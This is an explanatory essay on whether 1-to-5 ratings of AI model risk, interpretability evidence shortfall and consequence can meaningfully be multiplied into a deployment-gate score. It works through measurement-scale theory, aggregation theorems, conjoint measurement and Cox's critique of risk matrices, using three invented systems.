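# Can ordinal ratings of model risk, interpretability evidence and consequence be multiplied into AI deployment decisions?

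## The multiplied score and the four kinds of measurement scale

A deployment gate is a rule for deciding, from an assessment of an AI system, whether to permit its use, permit it with conditions, or refuse it. Test results alone don't settle that decision. If a model answers 94% of test questions correctly, somebody still has to judge whether that is good enough for a hospital, or for a shopping website. According to NIST's *Manage*, a chapter of the playbook that accompanies the US standards agency's AI risk framework, every organisation has to determine whether the system meets its objectives and whether "its development or deployment should proceed".

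Some recent proposals write the gate as a formula. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), software agents go through simulations before release. An agent is approved if its pass rate is at least 95%, is not released if the rate is below 80%, and goes to a human reviewer if the rate is in between. *AgentAssay* (2026) has similar outcomes but uses both the verdict on a test suite and a measure of how much the tests covered, so an agent that passes with low coverage also goes to a person. The gate in *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) has five dimensions (risk, alignment, externality, control and auditability), and in high-risk settings a system must by default reach the threshold on all five.

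Other organisations ask people who know the system to rate it on short scales, then combine the ratings arithmetically. Under the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), project teams score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact, then multiply the two to get a risk score. A risk that is likely (4) and would do moderate damage (3) scores 12. Teams then weigh the risk against their department's appetite for it and decide how to treat it.

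An organization can easily turn this score into a gate by choosing a threshold and refusing any system that reaches it. It can just as easily add interpretability evidence as a third factor. Two models can have the same test record while engineers have studied the workings of only one of them, and it seems odd to trust both equally. Interpretability evidence means findings about a model's internal workings, or explanations of its outputs, that someone offers in support of a safety claim. *CORTEX* (2025), a published composite score for AI risk, already takes some account of this, since the lack of an explainability layer in a decision tool affects one of its modifiers.

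Put the three together and the score is

risk rating × evidence shortfall rating × consequence rating

For the risk rating, assessors grade how likely the model is to fail or misbehave in the intended use. For the consequence rating, they grade how bad the harm would be if it did. For the interpretability rating, they grade how much evidence is missing, because if they graded how much there is, good evidence would raise the score. A 1 means that the interpretability evidence is about as complete as anyone could ask, and a 5 means that there is none. Each scale then runs from 1 to 5 with higher worse, and the composite score, which is the product of the three ratings, lies between 1 and 125.

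### Why multiplication looks natural

People who work with risk multiply often, and they are often justified in doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five technical meanings of the word. In one of the most common, a risk is an expectation value, the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by some measure of its severity. If an accident has a one in a thousand chance of happening and would kill 200 people, the risk in this sense is 0.2 expected deaths. Mathematicians have computed such values since the 17th century, but risk analysts began calling them "risk" only with the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American study of nuclear power.

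The expected loss is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its loss. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of costing its owner £1,000 and a 1% chance of costing £50,000, and that the two can't both happen. The expected loss is £100 plus £500, or £600. This is the average loss over a long run of such cases, though no single case would produce a loss of exactly £600.

Products of three factors are respectable too. Banks use one for loans, which the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) writes as

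EL = PD × EAD × LGD

Here PD is the probability that the borrower defaults within a year, EAD is the amount outstanding at default, and LGD is the share of that amount the bank will not recover. For a £100,000 loan with a 2% chance of default and 40% of the money lost if default happens, the expected loss is 0.02 × £100,000 × 0.4, or £800. A bank with a thousand such loans can expect to lose about £800,000 in an average year, and it can check that figure against its accounts. The three factors and the expected loss are all real quantities, and halving the chance of default halves the expected loss.

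In a version for AI, *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) expresses the expected loss from a system's failures as the product of the probability that it fails, the probability that a failure leads to harm despite the safeguards, and the expected severity of that harm. Suppose an agent gets one in a hundred refund requests wrong, a checking step catches nine out of ten of those errors, and the errors that slip through cost £50 on average. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.1 × £50, or five pence per request. The formula follows from the ordinary rules of probability, though nobody has yet tested whether the wider framework around it improves decisions.

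The three-factor rating score has the same structure as Srivastava's formula, with a modifying factor between likelihood and severity, but the modifying factors differ. Srivastava's is the probability that a failure gets past the safeguards and hurts somebody. The rating score uses an evidence shortfall, which isn't a probability. A model does not fail more often, or do more damage when it fails, because nobody has looked inside it. The missing evidence changes how far anyone should trust the likelihood and severity ratings, and expected loss has no separate term for that.

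The outer factors are also a problem, because they are grades and the formula requires amounts. The UK toolkit publishes the bands behind its grades. An impact of 1 covers financial losses under £10,000 and an impact of 5 covers losses above £1 million, so the grade rises fivefold while the loss rises more than a hundredfold. A likelihood of 1 means under 5% and a likelihood of 5 means over 80%, which is more than sixteen times as likely. The grades show the order of the bands but not their size. Srivastava therefore excludes ordinal assessments from the multiplication.

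### Stevens's four scales

The vocabulary for this difference comes from psychology. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee of physicists and psychologists to decide whether anyone could measure human sensation, such as how loud a tone seems. The committee debated for seven years and could not agree, mostly because its members meant different things by "measurement". *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) proposed to resolve the dispute by defining measurement as any assignment of numerals to things according to a rule, and then asking which kind of scale the rule produces. The kind of scale depends on how much the numbers can be changed while the scale still serves its purpose.

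| Scale | Everyday example | Changes that leave the scale intact | Arithmetic with meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football shirts | Swap any numbers, so long as each player keeps a different one | Same or different; counting cases |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any new numbers in the same order | Greater or less; the median |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | Adding and subtracting differences; the mean |
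| Ratio | Length, weight, money | Multiply by a positive constant | All of these, and multiplying and dividing |

Shirt numbers are only names. If players 4 and 9 trade shirts, nothing about the players changes, so the ratio of 9 to 4 doesn't compare them. With a nominal scale like this one, you can still count how many things share a label and find the most common label.

The hardness scale for minerals runs from 1 for the softest to 10 for the hardest. It shows only which mineral is harder. The step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9, and a mineral at 8 isn't twice as hard as one at 4. House numbers are similar, and *S. S. Stevens Revisited* includes street numbers among its ordinal examples. Number 40 is further up the road than number 20, but the numbers don't show how much further. A median is valid on an ordinal scale, because the middle item stays in the middle under any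 labels that keep the order, but a mean is not.

The Celsius scale has equal steps, but its zero is a convention. Differences in temperature are therefore meaningful, so we can say that a room warmed by ten degrees in the morning and by another ten in the afternoon. But it makes no sense to say that 60 °C is twice as hot as 30 °C, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, because the ratio depends on the scale. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 140 and 86, and their ratio is about 1.6.

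Length, weight, money and counts have a true zero, so ratios between their values don't depend on the unit. A plank twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres. These quantities can therefore be multiplied meaningfully. A price per metre times a number of metres gives a total price, and the total is the same if the price and length are both converted to feet.

Probability does not fit neatly into the four types. Stevens later classed it as a ratio scale with a natural unit, or "absolute" scale, whose units can't be changed because certainty is always 1. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, count percentages among the cases that the four types fail to cover, because percentages are bounded at both ends. Either view allows probability to be multiplied in an expected loss, which requires only that a 20%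 chance be twice a 10% chance.

Ratings from 1 to 5 are ordinal unless someone shows otherwise. An assessor who gives a 4 for consequence has judged the harm worse than a 3 and milder than a 5, but the procedure doesn't establish that it is twice as bad as a 2. The labels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 would record the same order equally well but give different products.

People constantly break these rules, though, and often do no harm. Teachers average grades, and psychologists compute means on ordinal scales. Stevens conceded that the psychologists' practice had "a kind of pragmatic sanction", since in numerous instances it leads to fruitful results, but he advised caution, especially with the conclusions. Velleman and Wilkinson go further and argue that experience, not the type of scale, should determine which statistics to use, and that supposedly forbidden ones have proved useful in making decisions.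 They are writing about data analysis, where analysts can usually check a poor summary against more data sooner or later. A deployment gate may get no such check before the system is in use. Still, a number can be useful even if the scale doesn't permit the arithmetic that produced it.

### Three systems and a gate at 30

Three invented systems, P, Q and S, illustrate how a multiplied score works. The deployment gate blocks any system that scores 30 or more.

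| System | Risk | Evidence shortfall | Consequence | Score | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 | Passes |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 5 | 30 | Blocked |
| S | 1 | 5 | 5 | 25 | Passes |

P has middling ratings on all three scales. Q fails less often than P and has the same amount of interpretability evidence, but a failure would get the worst possible consequence rating. Q's score is exactly at the threshold, and the gate stops it.

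S has the worst possible consequence rating, the same as Q's, and nobody knows anything about its internals. It still gets the lowest score of the three and is deployed, but only because its risk is rated 1. Since there is no evidence from inside the model, that rating must rest on the model's observed behavior. If the assessors had rated the risk 2, the score would have been 50, far above the limit for deployment.

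This is a compensatory rule, meaning that a good rating on one scale can make up for a bad one on another. With these scales and this threshold, the gate can never block a system with a 1 on any scale, because its score is at most 1 × 5 × 5, or 25. This is true of S. It is also true of a system with grades of 5, 1 and 5, which would pass because its engineers understand it well, even though it is very likely to fail, with the worst consequences.

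The score may be broken, but S alone doesn't prove it. If the risk rating of 1 means a one in a billion chance of failure, letting S through might be quite sensible. It helps to separate three questions.

- Does the product have meaning? That is, does a score of 27 correspond to anything in the world, as £800 corresponds to an average loss on a loan?
- Does it rank risks well? A score can fail here by placing the smaller of two risks above the larger, or by giving very different risks the same number.
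- Does it decide well? The gate should stop the systems that ought to stay out of use and let the others through.

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. A meaningless product may still rank some pairs correctly. If one system is worse than another on all three scales, it gets the higher score under any positive labels that keep the order. A wrong ranking may also leave the decision unchanged. If P and S were in the wrong order, the gate would still let both through. And a meaningful number can lead to a bad decision when someone uses it for the wrong purpose. For example, expected loss on a bank's loans is an average, and a bank that prepared only for the average could fail in a bad year, so the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has banks hold capital against losses above it.

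## What measurement theory permits

An ordinal scale fixes only the order of its grades, so the numbers assigned to them can be any that keep that order. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (Marichal, 2009) gives the example of an air-quality scale, used by several cities, that runs from 1 for unhealthy air to 5 for excellent air. The cities could just as well use 1, 7, 8, 15 and 23. Measurement theorists call a statement that uses a scale meaningful if it stays true, or stays false, when the scale is replaced by any other acceptable version of it. By this test, "Tuesday's air was better than Monday's" is meaningful but "Tuesday's air was twice as good as Monday's" is not, because grades of 4 and 2 on the old scale become 15 and 7 on the new one.

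The choice of labels on an ordinal scale can affect a finding even when nobody plans to change them. Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, illustrate this with a mathematics test whose scores give only the order of the children. Squaring every score keeps the children in the same order, but a standard comparison of averages might show that boys outperform girls on the original scores and show no difference on the squared ones. Neither set of scores is a better record of what the children can do, so the finding depends on a choice of scale that the researcher probably never noticed making.

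### Relabelling P, Q and S

The multiplied score also depends on how the grades are numbered. In the order risk, evidence shortfall, consequence, system P has the grades 3, 3, 3 and scores 27, while Q has 2, 3, 5 and scores 30. A gate at 30 therefore blocks Q and passes P. Relabeling the grades 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 on all three scales leaves the assessors' judgments unchanged, but P now scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and Q scores 2 × 4 × 6 = 48. Any threshold low enough to block Q now also blocks P, so no threshold can reproduce the original decisions.

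Depending on which labels are chosen, the three systems can come out in any of the six possible orders.

| Labels for the five grades | P | Q | S | Order, worst first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 27 | 30 | 25 | Q, P, S |
| 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 64 | 48 | 36 | P, Q, S |
| 1, 3, 4, 5, 9 | 64 | 108 | 81 | Q, S, P |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 | S, Q, P |
| 1, 2, 5, 8, 11 | 125 | 110 | 121 | P, S, Q |
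| 1, 2, 5, 8, 12 | 125 | 120 | 144 | S, P, Q |

The bottom two rows differ only in the label for the worst grade, which is 11 in one and 12 in the other. This difference moves S from the middle to the top.

Ordinal grades are enough to rank two systems when one is at least as bad as the other on every scale. Three scales of five grades have 125 combinations, which make 7,750 pairs, and 3,250 of those pairs can be ranked this way without multiplication. The other 4,500 pairs, or 58%, involve a trade-off between scales. If each scale may have its own numerical labels, then in every one of these pairs either combination can have the higher product, depending on the labels chosen. So the product adds something to the grades only where there is a trade-off, and the ranking it produces there depends on the choice of labels.

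### Rules for a shared scale

Some ways of combining ratings do pass the test, and mathematicians have worked out exactly which ones. Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, survey the results. Suppose that all the ratings use one common scale, so that a 4 for risk is the same level of badness as a 4 for consequence. Anyone who relabels the scale must then relabel all the ratings together. Write *x* and *y* for two systems' lists of ratings, F for the rule that turns a list into a score, and φ for any relabelling that keeps the order. The rule passes if

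F(*x*) < F(*y*) implies F(φ(*x*)) < F(φ(*y*))

and if systems that tie before the relabelling still tie after it.

Add two more conditions. Raising a rating must never lower the score, and the labels may be any numbers in an open interval, so that no grade has a fixed end label. Then F passes exactly when it has the form

F(*x*) = g(p(*x*))

Here p combines the ratings using only the operations "take the smaller" and "take the larger", and g is either constant or strictly increasing, in which case it just relabels the result. For three ratings, there are 18 possible versions of p. If the rule has to treat the three ratings alike, p can only be the lowest, middle or highest rating.

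Taking the highest of the three ratings gives a cautious gate, which scores a system by its worst grade. P then scores 3, and Q and S both score 5. (On scales where a high grade is good, the same rule takes the minimum and is usually called that.) A less symmetrical rule takes the larger of the risk and evidence shortfall ratings, then the smaller of that and the consequence rating. A system scores at least 4 under this rule if its consequence rating and at least one of the other two are 4 or higher. P and Q score 3 and S scores 5. Relabelling the five grades as 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 changes these scores to 4, 4 and 6 but keeps their order.

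To see why no other rule works, suppose a system with the same grade on every scale gets that grade as its score, so that 4, 4, 4 scores 4. If the rule also gives Q's ratings of 2, 3, 5 a score of 4, the two systems tie. Relabelling 4 as 4.5 keeps the grades in the same order, so it should not break the tie. But Q has no 4s, so it still scores 4, while the other system now scores 4.5. A rule can avoid this only by always returning one of the ratings it was given, which for Q means 2, 3 or 5. Which one it returns can depend only on how the ratings are ordered, since a relabelling can turn any three ratings into any other three in the same order. If the score must also never fall when a rating rises, only combinations of minimum and maximum remain.

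Adding the ratings instead of multiplying them would not solve the problem, because relabelling can also change which average is higher. Marichal and Mesiar compare the pair 3 and 5, which averages 4, with the pair 1 and 8, which averages 4.5. Relabelling the 3 as 4 and the 5 as 7 keeps the ratings in the same order but raises the first average to 5.5, while the second is still 4.5.

### Rules for separate scales

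A common scale is a strong assumption. Nothing in the UK government's toolkit establishes that its top grade for likelihood is as bad as its top grade for impact, which covers losses above £1 million. It's even harder to say what level of missing interpretability evidence would be as bad as a loss of £1 million. If the grades on different scales don't correspond, each scale can be relabelled independently, and a rule's conclusions must hold under many more relabellings.

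Almost nothing does. With open-ended labels, Marichal and Mesiar show, the only rules that pass have the form

F(*x*) = g(*x*ₖ)

where *x*ₖ is one of the ratings, the same one for every system, and g is strictly monotonic or constant. In other words, the score depends on a single rating and ignores the rest. A rule that treats all the ratings alike can't favour one of them, so it has to give every system the same score.

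Relabelling each ordinal scale separately destroys all information about trade-offs between them. Compare a system that has risk 2 and consequence 5 with one that has risk 3 and consequence 3. Relabelling the scales, while preserving the order of each, can turn this pair into any other pair in which one system has the lower risk and the higher consequence. A rule that is unaffected by relabelling must therefore decide all such pairs the same way. If it ranks the system with the higher consequence first in one pair, it must do so in every pair, however small the difference in consequence and however large the difference in risk. Risk could then matter only as a tie-breaker between systems with the same consequence. But on continuous scales a single score can't record the tie-breaks, because each level of consequence would need its own interval of scores for the different levels of risk, and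 there are too many levels for the intervals to fit without overlapping. The score therefore can't depend on risk at all.

The numbers assigned to five ordinal grades can be spaced unevenly, as long as they keep the grades in order. Comparing consequence first, and risk only to break ties, is a good way to rank the 25 combinations of grades, and the ranking stays the same under any relabelling that preserves the order of each scale. Somebody still has to decide which scale comes first and accept that the smallest difference in it outweighs any difference in the other.

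The cautious rule from the previous case, which treats a system as being as bad as its worst grade, can rank systems differently when the scales are relabelled separately. Suppose one system has a 4 for risk and 1s elsewhere, and another has a 3 for consequence and 1s elsewhere. The rule rates the first system as worse. If the risk scale alone is relabelled as 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, the first system scores 2.5 while the second still scores 3, so the ranking reverses. The minimum rule, which is a maximum on these scales, is therefore safer than the product, but it still assumes that a 4 for risk is equal to a 4 for consequence. An organisation that adopts the rule needs some reason to assume this. It could define the grades by the response they call for, so that a 4 on any scale means, for example, that this problem alone would justify a review by senior staff.

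The result is slightly less restrictive when every acceptable labelling gives the lowest and highest grades the same two numbers, a case Marichal and Mesiar also cover. A rule can then single out those grades even when the scales have nothing else in common. For example, a gate could block any system with the worst grade on any scale, and otherwise go by consequence alone. It would block both Q and S. This veto works because relabelling the grades in between doesn't change which grade is worst.

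### Products of quantities with units

Products of ratio-scale quantities survive any change of units. In fact they are about all that survives when the quantities have independent units. Marichal and Mesiar cite a theorem for the case in which all the inputs, and the result, are on ratio scales. The continuous functions that pass are exactly

F(*x*) = a · *x*₁^c₁ · *x*₂^c₂ · … · *x*ₙ^cₙ

where a is a positive constant and the exponents can be any real numbers. A sum fails here. If you rank parcels by kilograms plus metres, the ranking can change when you switch to grams.

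The theorem doesn't fix the exponents. Momentum is mass times velocity, and kinetic energy is half of mass times velocity squared. Units allow both formulas, and you need physics to know which one to use. Similarly, the exponents of 1 in the formula for expected loss come from the rules of probability. Someone who had true ratio measurements of risk, evidence shortfall and consequence would still have to justify using a plain product rather than, say, one with consequence squared.

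### Conjoint measurement

Measurement can also yield multiplicative values without starting from units. Members of the British Association committee that Stevens was answering had doubted that sensations could be measured, because two sensations cannot be laid end to end like rods. In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a theory, now called conjoint measurement, which showed that measurement does not require laying things end to end. The economist Gérard Debreu had reached similar results in 1960.

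The theory starts from a ranking of whole combinations. Luce (1965) uses moving bodies as an example. Suppose we can tell which of two bodies has more kinetic energy, but have no scale for mass or for velocity. If the ranking of mass and velocity pairs is consistent enough, there are numbers φ₁ for the masses and φ₂ for the velocities such that one body has more energy than another exactly when

φ₁(m) + φ₂(v) > φ₁(m′) + φ₂(v′)

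Taking exponentials of these numbers turns the sums into products, so the same ranking gives multiplicative values for mass and velocity. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, mention a case from psychology, in which a sound's intensity and frequency together produce its loudness.

To be "consistent enough", a ranking must meet several conditions. One is independence. If a consequence of 4 is worse than a consequence of 3 at one level of risk, it must be worse at every level of risk. Another is double cancellation. Write (a, x) for a system with risk a and consequence x. If (a, y) is at least as bad as (b, x), and (b, z) is at least as bad as (c, y), then (a, z) must be at least as bad as (c, x). This follows from adding the two inequalities, since b and y cancel. If a ranking violates double cancellation, no values for the grades can reproduce it, whether by adding or by multiplying.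 The full theory also requires that each scale have enough levels and that no level be infinitely far above another.

A small invented example shows where the values come from. A panel looks at two scales, risk and consequence, with three grades each, and agrees on three ties:

- Risk 2 with consequence 1 is as bad as risk 1 with consequence 2.
- Risk 3 with consequence 1 is as bad as risk 2 with consequence 2.
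- Risk 1 with consequence 3 is as bad as risk 3 with consequence 2.

If the lowest grade on each scale has the value 1 and risk 2 has the value 2, then consequence 2 must also have the value 2 because of the first tie. Risk 3 is worth 2 × 2, or 4, because of the second tie, and consequence 3 is worth 4 × 2, or 8, because of the third. The risk grades are therefore worth 1, 2 and 4, and the consequence grades 1, 2 and 8. If the rest of the panel's ranking is consistent with these ties, multiplying the values reproduces it.

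Multiplying the labels can rank combinations differently from the panel's values. Risk 2 with consequence 2 has a label product of 4, and risk 1 with consequence 3 has a label product of 3, so by that measure the first combination is worse. The panel's values are 4 for the first and 8 for the second, so the second is worse. The panel didn't use the labels 1, 2 and 3 in its calculation, and would have arrived at the same values if it had called the grades A, B and C.

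Even these values do not form a ratio scale. The value of 2 for the second risk grade was arbitrary. If it were 3, the risk grades would be 1, 3 and 9, the consequence grades would be 1, 3 and 27, and the products would rank the combinations in the same order. So the products can show that one combination is worse than another, but not that it is twice as bad. With few grades and no exact ties, the values may be even less constrained. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* examines how far the values are unique when every scale has a finite number of levels.

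Conjoint measurement could therefore justify multiplying three ratings, but only with different numbers in place of 1 to 5, and only after people had ranked many whole systems. The ranking might also fail the conditions. For example, a panel may think that missing interpretability evidence matters a lot when the potential harm is grave and not at all when it is trivial. A product can represent that only if trivial harm has the value zero, in which case the risk rating also stops mattering for trivial harms. Even if the ranking met the conditions, that would show only that the panel's opinion is coherent, whereas in Luce's case the order of moving bodies by energy is a fact about the bodies.

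### The critics of Stevens

Statisticians objected early to the idea that scale types should limit calculations. The most famous objection is a comic story, Lord (1953), *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*. A retired professor sells two-digit shirt numbers to football teams from a vending machine, and the freshman team complains that its numbers are too low. The professor believes that such numbers should not be added because they are only names, but a statistician adds them anyway. The machine's numbers average 54.3, with a standard deviation of 16.0, while the 1,600 that the freshmen bought average 50.3. That gap is ten times what chance would typically produce in a sample of that size, and its probability is below 1% however the population is distributed. When the professor protests that these aren't even ordinal numbers, the statistician replies, "The numbers don't know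 that." The professor then draws more than a billion new samples from the machine, and only two have averages as far out as the freshmen's.

Lord described his memorandum *On the Statistical Treatment of Test Scores* (1952) in its abstract as an earnest attempt to dispel a popular "libel" on test scores and the statistical work people do with them.

Zand Scholten and Borsboom reply that the statistician's question is about the machine, not the players. The numbers are nominal as names for players, but the average of a batch also measures how far the machine is biased towards high or low numbers, and they argue that this bias has equal units. If so, the calculation is legitimate under Stevens's own rules. I find no way to use Lord's story for the deployment score without a similar argument about what the score measures.

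The score would have to measure some property of its own, such as the expected number of incidents, and somebody would have to show that it does. For a deployment gate, that would mean comparing past scores with what the systems later did, much as the professor in Lord's "On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers" could check his numbers by drawing again from the machine.

Velleman and Wilkinson object more broadly that the scale type of data depends on the question. In their example, guests at a reception got consecutively numbered raffle tickets, and the winning number was 126. One guest used the number as a name when she checked whether it matched her ticket, then as a count when she remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people there. Both uses were correct. They also cite simulations in which the choice between ordinal and interval methods made little difference for typical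 data. But those results concern statistics computed from many observations, and they relied partly on how averages of large samples behave. A composite score combines only three ratings of one system, so it can't rely on that behavior.

Louis Guttman, a critic of Stevens, wrote that "Permission is not required in data analysis." He thought analysts instead need a loss function, which states how serious each kind of error is. On this view, analysts don't have to follow Stevens's rules about which calculations a scale permits, but that does little to justify multiplying the ratings. A deployment decision can be wrong because it releases a system that should have stayed out of use or refuses one that should have gone ahead, and the multiplied score contains no estimate of how serious either error would be.

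Velleman and Wilkinson do keep a role for scale types. After reaching a conclusion, they write, an analyst should check whether the kind of scale it depends on is reasonable for the data. This is a useful thing to do with P and Q. They have the same evidence shortfall, so that factor cancels, and the product puts Q above P only if

(consequence 5 ÷ consequence 3) > (risk 3 ÷ risk 2)

The labels make a grade 5 harm 1.67 times as bad as a grade 3 harm, and risk 3 1.5 times as likely as risk 2. Scoring the worst consequence 4.4 instead of 5 would reverse the order. But assessors may know enough about the real ratios to settle it. If they are confident that a grade 5 harm is at least ten times as bad as a grade 3 harm, and that risk 3 is at most four times as likely as risk 2, then Q has the larger expected loss and the product ranks the pair correctly. Larroulet Philippi, in *On Measurement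 Scales*, argues that the division into ordinal and interval scales is too coarse and the usual rules too restrictive. This looks like a good example, since the assessors can rank the pair by knowing more than the order of the grades but less than their exact ratios.

To compare S with P or Q, the assessors would also need to know how many times worse an evidence shortfall of 5 is than a shortfall of 3. They can measure consequence in money and risk by frequency, but missing evidence has no obvious unit.

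### The product as a decision table

A defender of the product can accept everything so far and still keep the gate, by arguing that the gate never uses the score as a quantity. Once an organisation has fixed the labels at 1 to 5 and the threshold at 30, the formula is just a short way of writing a decision table, which lists the decision for every combination of grades. The decision is to refuse the system in 44 of the table's 125 rows and to permit it in the other 81. Relabelling the grades changes the names of the rows but not the decisions.

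I think this is right, and the mathematics supports it.

Marichal and Mesiar warn in a footnote that a function on one given scale differs from a function that works on every scale. For two ratings on a common scale with open-ended labels, only four rules return a grade on that scale and still hold under every relabelling. They return the first rating, the second, the smaller or the larger. But if the scale has five fixed grades, measurement theory permits any table that assigns a grade to each pair of grades, and there are 5²⁵ such tables, or about 298 quadrillion.

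So the defence justifies the gate as a procedure. Two teams that give a system the same grades will reach the same decision. The gate will never refuse one system and permit another that is at least as bad on every scale. Staff can also work out the answer in their heads, which is harder with a list of 125 rows.

The defence gives up the product as a reason for the decisions. There are 267,227,532 ways to divide the 125 combinations into permitted and refused so that a worse grade never turns a refusal into a permission, counting the two gates that permit or refuse everything. Multiplying the labels 1 to 5 and choosing a threshold can produce 31 of them. Other labels produce others. With the labels 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and a threshold of 128, the gate still blocks Q and passes P, and it refuses every combination that the original gate refuses. It also refuses nine more, including S, each with a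 1 on one scale and either two 5s or a 4 and a 5 on the others. Both gates are equally easy to compute. Whether S goes into use depends on the choice of labels, and the organisation has to defend that choice as it would defend any other row of a table.

Of the 81 combinations that the original gate permits, 61 pass simply because they have a 1 on at least one scale. Multiplication also ignores which scale the 1 is on, so 5, 1, 5 and 5, 5, 1 get the same score. Someone filling in the table by hand would have to consider these two cases separately. It may be sensible to permit 5, 5, 1, an opaque system that fails constantly but does almost no harm, and to refuse 5, 1, 5, where failures are just as likely and the harm is the worst possible.

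The defence also applies only to the gate. A team that cuts a system's score from 60 to 30 and reports that it has halved the risk is again treating the score as a quantity, as is a manager who averages the scores of a department's systems. Even changing the threshold relies on the ranking. If the organisation becomes more cautious and lowers the threshold from 30 to 26, it will withdraw P and leave S in use, whereas under the doubling labels a stricter gate would withdraw S before P.

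## Mathematical tests of risk matrices and rating products

Relabelling the grades can change which of two products is larger, but it doesn't show how often products rank real risks wrongly, which depends on the amounts the grades represent. Most of the work on this concerns just two ratings, likelihood and consequence. Organisations lay these out as a risk matrix, a table that assigns a risk level to each pair of grades. In a typical template from BSO (2026), a health service body in Northern Ireland, each rating has five grades, each cell contains the product of its two grades, and scores from 1 to 3 make up the lowest risk level.

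Probability and loss are real quantities, so an analyst can calculate the expected loss of the risks in each cell and check whether the matrix ranks them in the same order.

### Random pairs of hazards

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, tested risk matrices against a quantitative measure of risk and supplied most of the arguments that critics still use. He put probability and consequence each on a scale from 0 to 1 and defined risk as their product, so every hazard is a point in a square. He also assumed that hazards are spread evenly over the square, so that probability and consequence are unrelated. He found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly selected pairs of hazards.

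A comparison of two hazards is unambiguous if their levels determine which has the higher risk, wherever the hazards lie within their cells. The smallest matrix has two grades on each scale, with the cut at 0.5. A hazard is Low if both its grades are low, High if both are high, and Medium otherwise. Two random hazards get the same level three times in eight, and the matrix then can't rank them. One is High and the other Low one time in eight, and this order is always right because a High hazard has a risk of at least 0.25 and a Low one has a risk of at most 0.25. In the remaining half of cases, only one hazard is Medium, and the order may be wrong. For example, a hazard with a probability of 0.9 and a consequence of 0.1 is Medium with a risk of 0.09, while one with a probability and consequence of 0.4 each is Low with a risk of 0.16.

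But an ambiguous matrix can still usually rank risks correctly. On Cox's assumptions, a Medium hazard in this matrix has a larger risk than a Low one 83% of the time, and a High hazard has a larger risk than a Medium one 98% of the time. Someone who follows the matrix and tosses a coin when two hazards have the same rating will pick the larger risk in about 76% of random pairs, compared with 50% for a coin alone. The 10% figure counts only the pairs whose order the matrix guarantees, so it understates how often the matrix gets the order right.

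### Limits on colouring

Cox then asked what a well-designed matrix could guarantee. Most matrices color the lowest risk level green and the highest red, with yellow or orange in between. His minimum requirement, weak consistency, is that every hazard in a red cell has a larger risk than every hazard in a green cell, with no condition on yellow cells.

Even this rules out a good many designs. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post that works through the proofs, shows first that a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. Hazards of equal risk lie on a curve

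probability × consequence = n

which slopes downwards, because a higher consequence needs a lower probability to keep the product the same. The edges of cells are horizontal or vertical. The curve through the middle of a shared edge therefore cuts through both cells, and leaves part of the green cell above it and part of the red cell below. Suppose the cells meet at a probability of 0.4 and both cover consequences from 0.4 to 0.6, with red on top. A red hazard at 0.41 and 0.41 has a risk of 0.17, while a green one with probability 0.39 and consequence 0.59 has a risk of 0.23.

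A red cell also cannot lie in the lowest row or the lowest column. Such a cell contains hazards whose probability or consequence is almost zero, so their risk is almost zero and some green hazard will have a higher risk. Together the two results mean that a weakly consistent matrix needs at least three colours.

A second requirement, betweenness, is that a hazard that gets steadily more likely and more harmful should pass through a middle colour between green and red, so that a small change can't turn green directly to red. A two-by-two matrix always fails, because a line through the centre goes straight from the lowest-risk cell to the highest-risk one. Cox's third condition, consistent colouring, is that equal risks should have the same colour. No grid can fully achieve this, because curves of equal risk don't follow the straight edges of cells, so Cox required it only for red and green.

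Together, the three conditions require every cell in the lowest row and column to be green and allow no red cells in the next row or column. Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix meets them, with five green cells, three yellow and one red. A four-by-four matrix also has only one, with seven green cells, five yellow and four red.

System S has a risk rating of 1, and Cox's theorem would make it green on likelihood and consequence alone, even though its consequence rating is 5. This is because of the scale used: if consequence can't exceed 1 and the lowest likelihood band ends at 0.2, no hazard in that band can have a risk above 0.2. Losses from an AI system have no such ceiling, and many organisations define their bands so that each covers amounts ten times those of the band below. The theorem doesn't apply to bands like these because the lowest row doesn't reach zero.

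### When likely harms are mild and grave ones rare

Cox's assumption that likelihood and consequence are unrelated is generous to the matrix. He also considered hazards for which one falls as the other rises. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, give his relationship as

frequency = z − severity

Setting z at 0.75 and using the matrix with two grades on each scale gives hazards like these:

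| Probability | Consequence | Risk | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.090 | Medium |

The Low hazard has the largest risk because the product of two positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. The largest risks on this line are therefore in the middle, where both grades are low. Whenever the matrix gives two of these hazards different levels, it puts them in the wrong order. Cox meant this by "worse than useless", since guessing at random would be right half the time.

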